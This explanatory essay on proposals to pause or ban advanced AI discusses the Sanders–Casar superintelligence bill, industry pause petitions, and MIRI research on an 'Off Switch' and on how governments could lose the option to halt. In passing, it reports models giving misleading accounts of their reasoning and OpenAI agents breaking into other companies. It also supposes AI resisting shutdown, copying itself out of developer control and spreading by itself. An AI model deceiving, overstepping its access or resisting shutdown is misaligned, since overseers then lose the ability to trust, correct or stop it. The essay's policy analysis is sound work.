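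The first part of the definition seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text introduced on 23 September applies to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people. Under the earlier wording, which used the word "match", a prosecutor could have argued that a product already on sale was illegal.

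The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Such abilities are easier to test for than superintelligence. But some of the most advanced models already give misleading accounts of their reasoning, so the ban, read strictly, might cover existing models.

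The bill would place an immediate moratorium on other advanced AI, covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations. EU law presumes that systems above this figure pose a systemic risk, but it gives their developers extra duties rather than requiring them to stop. The moratorium would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

### A department that could refuse

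After the pause, advanced AI would be prohibited by default, much as embryo research is in Britain. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell it. The company would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

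Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum under British embryo law. The sponsors say this is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The plan submitted before development matters more than the approval before release. If the department can reject a plan, it can refuse a capability before anyone creates it. If it can only read the plan, its first decision about most models will come after training, and a company that never releases a model may not need approval at all. The ban on superintelligence would still cover an unreleased model, but the department would have to find out about the model to enforce it.

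The department would have far more authority to refuse than any body now examining AI, but it is less clear that it would study refusal well. The sponsors want rules for "safe and secure" development. Such rules let officials reject a model as dangerous but don't require anyone to ask whether it is worth having or what the country would lose without it. In 1982 the majority on Germany's nuclear commission also considered only safety, so it never weighed whether the country needed the Kalkar reactor.

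*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quotes Meta's statement that it would "stop development" of a system it could not operate safely, a similar statement from OpenAI, and Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause. The Anthropic example supports the sponsors' case best, because the company has since withdrawn its unconditional promise, and it could not have withdrawn a legal requirement.

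Some employees of AI developers support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

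The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress and, like the bill to revive the OTA, will lapse in early January 2027 if it does not pass. A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, appeared on the day of the announcement. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

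### Who asked for a pause, and on what terms

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments in an open letter to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A month later more than 800 signed an open statement against developing superintelligence, as The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported.

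In the summer of 2026, the requests began to come from inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, when it disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

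By September several politicians and campaigners had joined in, but they wanted different things.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | A globally coordinated mechanism for pausing |
| 28 July | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development |
| 28 July | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Voluntary slowing by developers, if society needs time to catch up |
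| 2 September | Brendan Steinhauser | An "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Presidents Trump and Xi |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar | An immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| 23 September | Ro Khanna, senior Democrat on the House committee on China | An agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards |

Of these, only Sanders and Casar asked a government to make companies stop now. Anthropic and the employees wanted the means to slow down later. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* describes the employees' petition as a call to slow the release of advanced models, but in the sentence it quotes, they ask only for "technical and governance tools". Altman did not sign, though he said on a podcast that OpenAI had stopped training the model behind the break-in, according to Semafor's *AI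 leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed that progress should slow.

Officials were also alarmed but did not agree on a pause. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the legislators who sponsored three state AI safety laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all." Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

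### Research on an off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) try to list what governments would have to work out to be able to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They call the technical, legal and institutional means of doing this an "Off Switch". They think a halt will be necessary, but they mainly ask governments to build the Off Switch first, which people can support without sharing the researchers' view of the danger.

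The proposal has three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A short pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last decades. The United States might begin alone if its lead over China were large enough, and use the time to negotiate.

Their questions about institutions are close to the ones that older assessment bodies faced:

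- Who would have the authority to order a halt, and through what chain of command?
- If an American president wanted to stop AI development tomorrow, which laws would allow it?
- Which existing agencies could write the rules, inspect and enforce, and what would need a new international body?
- How many false alarms are acceptable, given that a halt ordered too late is useless?
- How could governments keep anyone from using the off switch to seize power?

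The agenda contains about 400 questions but few answers. Barnett and Scher admit that the institutions needed for a pause are outside their expertise, and they cover them much more briefly than the control of computer chips. The gap matters because the result in the older cases often depended on whose approval was required and what happened by default if nobody gave it.

### How governments could lose the option

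*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make a later halt impossible even if governments wanted one. It assumes that governments would carry out a halt by banning training above a set amount of computing, gathering large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and restricting research that would weaken the limit. Other countries would be able to check all of this.

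The method works best before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. Its files may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and training leaves many copies. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Choosing not to deploy such a model therefore gives much weaker protection than not developing it.

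Barnett identifies 15 developments that could take the option away and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | What could happen | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They lose track of existing chips, or of new production | With difficulty |
| Chips | Someone defeats the monitoring | Yes |
| Limits on training | Developers train one model across many small sites, or restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
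| Limits on training | Better methods, or a new kind of AI, need far less computing | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, its files get out, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or relations between countries change for the worse | With difficulty |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody punishes violations | Yes |

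These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern makes sense. The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all involve methods or models, which people can copy, while a government can at least search for chips.

Better methods are estimated to cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, if a model took 10²⁵ calculations to train, a developer could match it a year later with between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²³. A pause that kept the Sanders–Casar limit fixed would therefore restrict AI development less each year. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably require limits on research too, which would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

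The paper also claims that steering or slowing AI development requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. If so, people who disagree about a halt could still build the same monitoring system, and the "Pacing the Frontier" petition suggests that some would. The claim holds for governments that want to be sure what every large training run is doing. Barnett accepts that it does not extend to approaches that provide less certainty, such as making companies liable for damage or having them report test results. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work also does not require monitoring chips.

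Barnett finds no clear point of no return, and so advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production in few hands, funding research on monitoring, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and exchanging information with China. Barnett calls the present burden relatively small. That is true of reporting, but less true of the advice to restrict small buyers from purchasing AI chips directly and have them rent computing from large data centres, which would make them depend on a few big companies. Croy saw a similar kind of drawback in Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

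### Rivals who do not stop

The most common objection to a halt is that other companies or countries would carry on. Each developer may prefer that all slow down, yet gain by continuing regardless of what the others do. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown or pause if others joined. A national law would solve the problem among American companies, which cannot easily make binding promises to one another, but it would not bind China.

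Sanders answers that President Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and Barnett adds that the two countries accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. The comparison is only partly useful because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one doing ordinary work. Countries would also have to open military sites that contain AI chips to inspectors.

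The United States may have more room to act first than the objection implies. In September Trump told the United Nations that America was leading China in AI "by a lot". If Trump is right, Barnett and Scher's idea of a short American pause followed by negotiation would be less risky, though nobody can measure the lead well.

Missile defence faced the same difficulty. The OTA said in 1985 that it had not considered an end to research partly because the Soviet Union was doing similar work. But the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was holding both sides back from most testing and deployment. Switzerland could keep modified crops out of its fields whatever its neighbours grew, and Britain could license embryo research alone, because most of the effects they cared about were domestic. A country can likewise refuse AI cameras by itself, but it would need other countries' cooperation to protect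 itself from a dangerous model trained abroad.

### Capabilities that nobody has named

A law against superintelligence has to define it, which is hard because it does not exist yet. The two versions of the Sanders–Casar definition show how much can depend on a word. A limit on computing is easier to enforce, but it catches harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. Supporters can reply that a rough limit is enough if a competent department can adjust it and test for precursors. This is reasonable if the law lets the department change the limit quickly.

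Older technologies had a milder form of this problem, because people knew roughly what each one was supposed to do. British law can stop embryo research at 14 days because days are easy to count. Carter had to invent a threshold for a near-perfect missile defence and set it at 100 megatons getting through. Swiss officials needed two legal opinions to settle whether their moratorium covered plants made with newer techniques.

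A developer may train a general-purpose AI model and find out only afterwards what it can do, so there may never have been a project to build the dangerous capability. This is the strongest objection to comparing AI with the older cases. Congress could stop paying for an airliner, and the EPSRC could hold back money for a balloon, because each was a separate project that someone had proposed. The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, a general technique with many possible products. But the biologists at Asilomar could sort experiments by danger in advance, because they knew which genes they meant to move.

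An AI body with power to stop development could control the training of general models above a certain size, or test them repeatedly during training and stop when a precursor to a dangerous capability appears. The first approach gives up useful capabilities along with dangerous ones. The second may come too late, since the developer would already have model files whose deletion nobody can verify. In either case, assessors would struggle to analyse the option of not building a model properly, because they would be comparing a world without it to a world with it while only guessing at its abilities.

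### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI development and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, and Barnett and Scher would allow narrow systems for problems in biology and medicine. These exceptions would preserve some of AI's benefits, but others may come only from stronger general models.

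Refusing the older technologies did far more harm in some cases than in others. Germany lost little electricity by leaving Kalkar switched off, while some British women became too old to have a healthy child before mitochondrial donation was legal. Barnett and Scher concede that earlier bans often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI is already useful to many people, and the more they rely on it, the harder it becomes to halt development, as Collingridge would have expected.

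A body that can stop AI development would hold unusual power. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that central control of computing brings a major risk of authoritarian rule, and hope to limit it through a treaty that binds every country equally. But they rate the risk of a harmful permanent regime as medium under a halt, the same as under today's light regulation. They rate the other main dangers as lower under a halt, and argue that a treaty is safer than letting one country win a race and impose its terms.

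Past regulators controlled much less. The HFEA licenses a small number of clinics and laboratories, and refusing a licence does not affect the rest of the economy. Nuclear power raised the issue more seriously, which is partly why the German commission included constitutional rights among its criteria. But neither required governments to monitor equipment that businesses use for many other purposes.

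Under the American proposal, the head of a cabinet department, chosen by the president, would grant or deny charters. A president could therefore appoint someone who grants them freely to speed development, or who denies them to companies that have fallen out of favour. The bill's expert board would only advise. The British model partly addresses this problem because its law gives people from outside the field a majority on the licensing authority.

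### A pause that never ends

Fears of an endless AI pause have a precedent in the repeated Swiss extensions. Unlike the Swiss law, the Sanders–Casar bill sets conditions for ending the pause, but they are administrative. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department's staff, and a president who wanted to end it could hire quickly and approve weak rules. In either case, no one would have to show whether advanced AI had become safer.

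Barnett and Scher propose that governments lift a moratorium once they have "justified confidence" that development would not cause a catastrophe, and permit more activities as understanding improves. This is the right kind of condition, but the researchers say the field lacks even a theoretical plan for meeting it, and they acknowledge that the halt could last for centuries. Opponents can fairly call this a ban that may never end. Supporters can answer that if nobody knows how to make a technology safe, caution requires a long halt. The bill could partly satisfy both sides by setting a date on which the department must publish its evidence and Congress must vote on whether to continue the moratorium.

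### Resilience, and the president's opposition

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would prioritise other measures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on those improvements. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

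Resilience has a clear advantage over a halt because a country can strengthen its hospitals, banks and computer networks without defining superintelligence or persuading China. It also helps against models that already exist. How much it helps depends on the harm. A bank can recover from a cyberattack, but Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up with threats such as engineered diseases, and no amount of preparation would help if people permanently lost control. The two approaches compete for money and attention more than they conflict in principle. Readers who think a permanent loss of control is very unlikely have good reason to put resilience first, while those who give it even a modest probability will also want a way to stop.

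The American government is not preparing to create a body with power to stop AI development. In his September speech to the United Nations, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported. Cappelletti adds that Trump had resisted calls for greater government oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei and Altman. However, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable, and that fears about hacking had pushed them into improvised regulation twice that summer, first of Anthropic models and then of an OpenAI model. The White House could therefore still intervene against a particular model in an emergency, but without the staff, rules or analysis that a permanent body could have provided.
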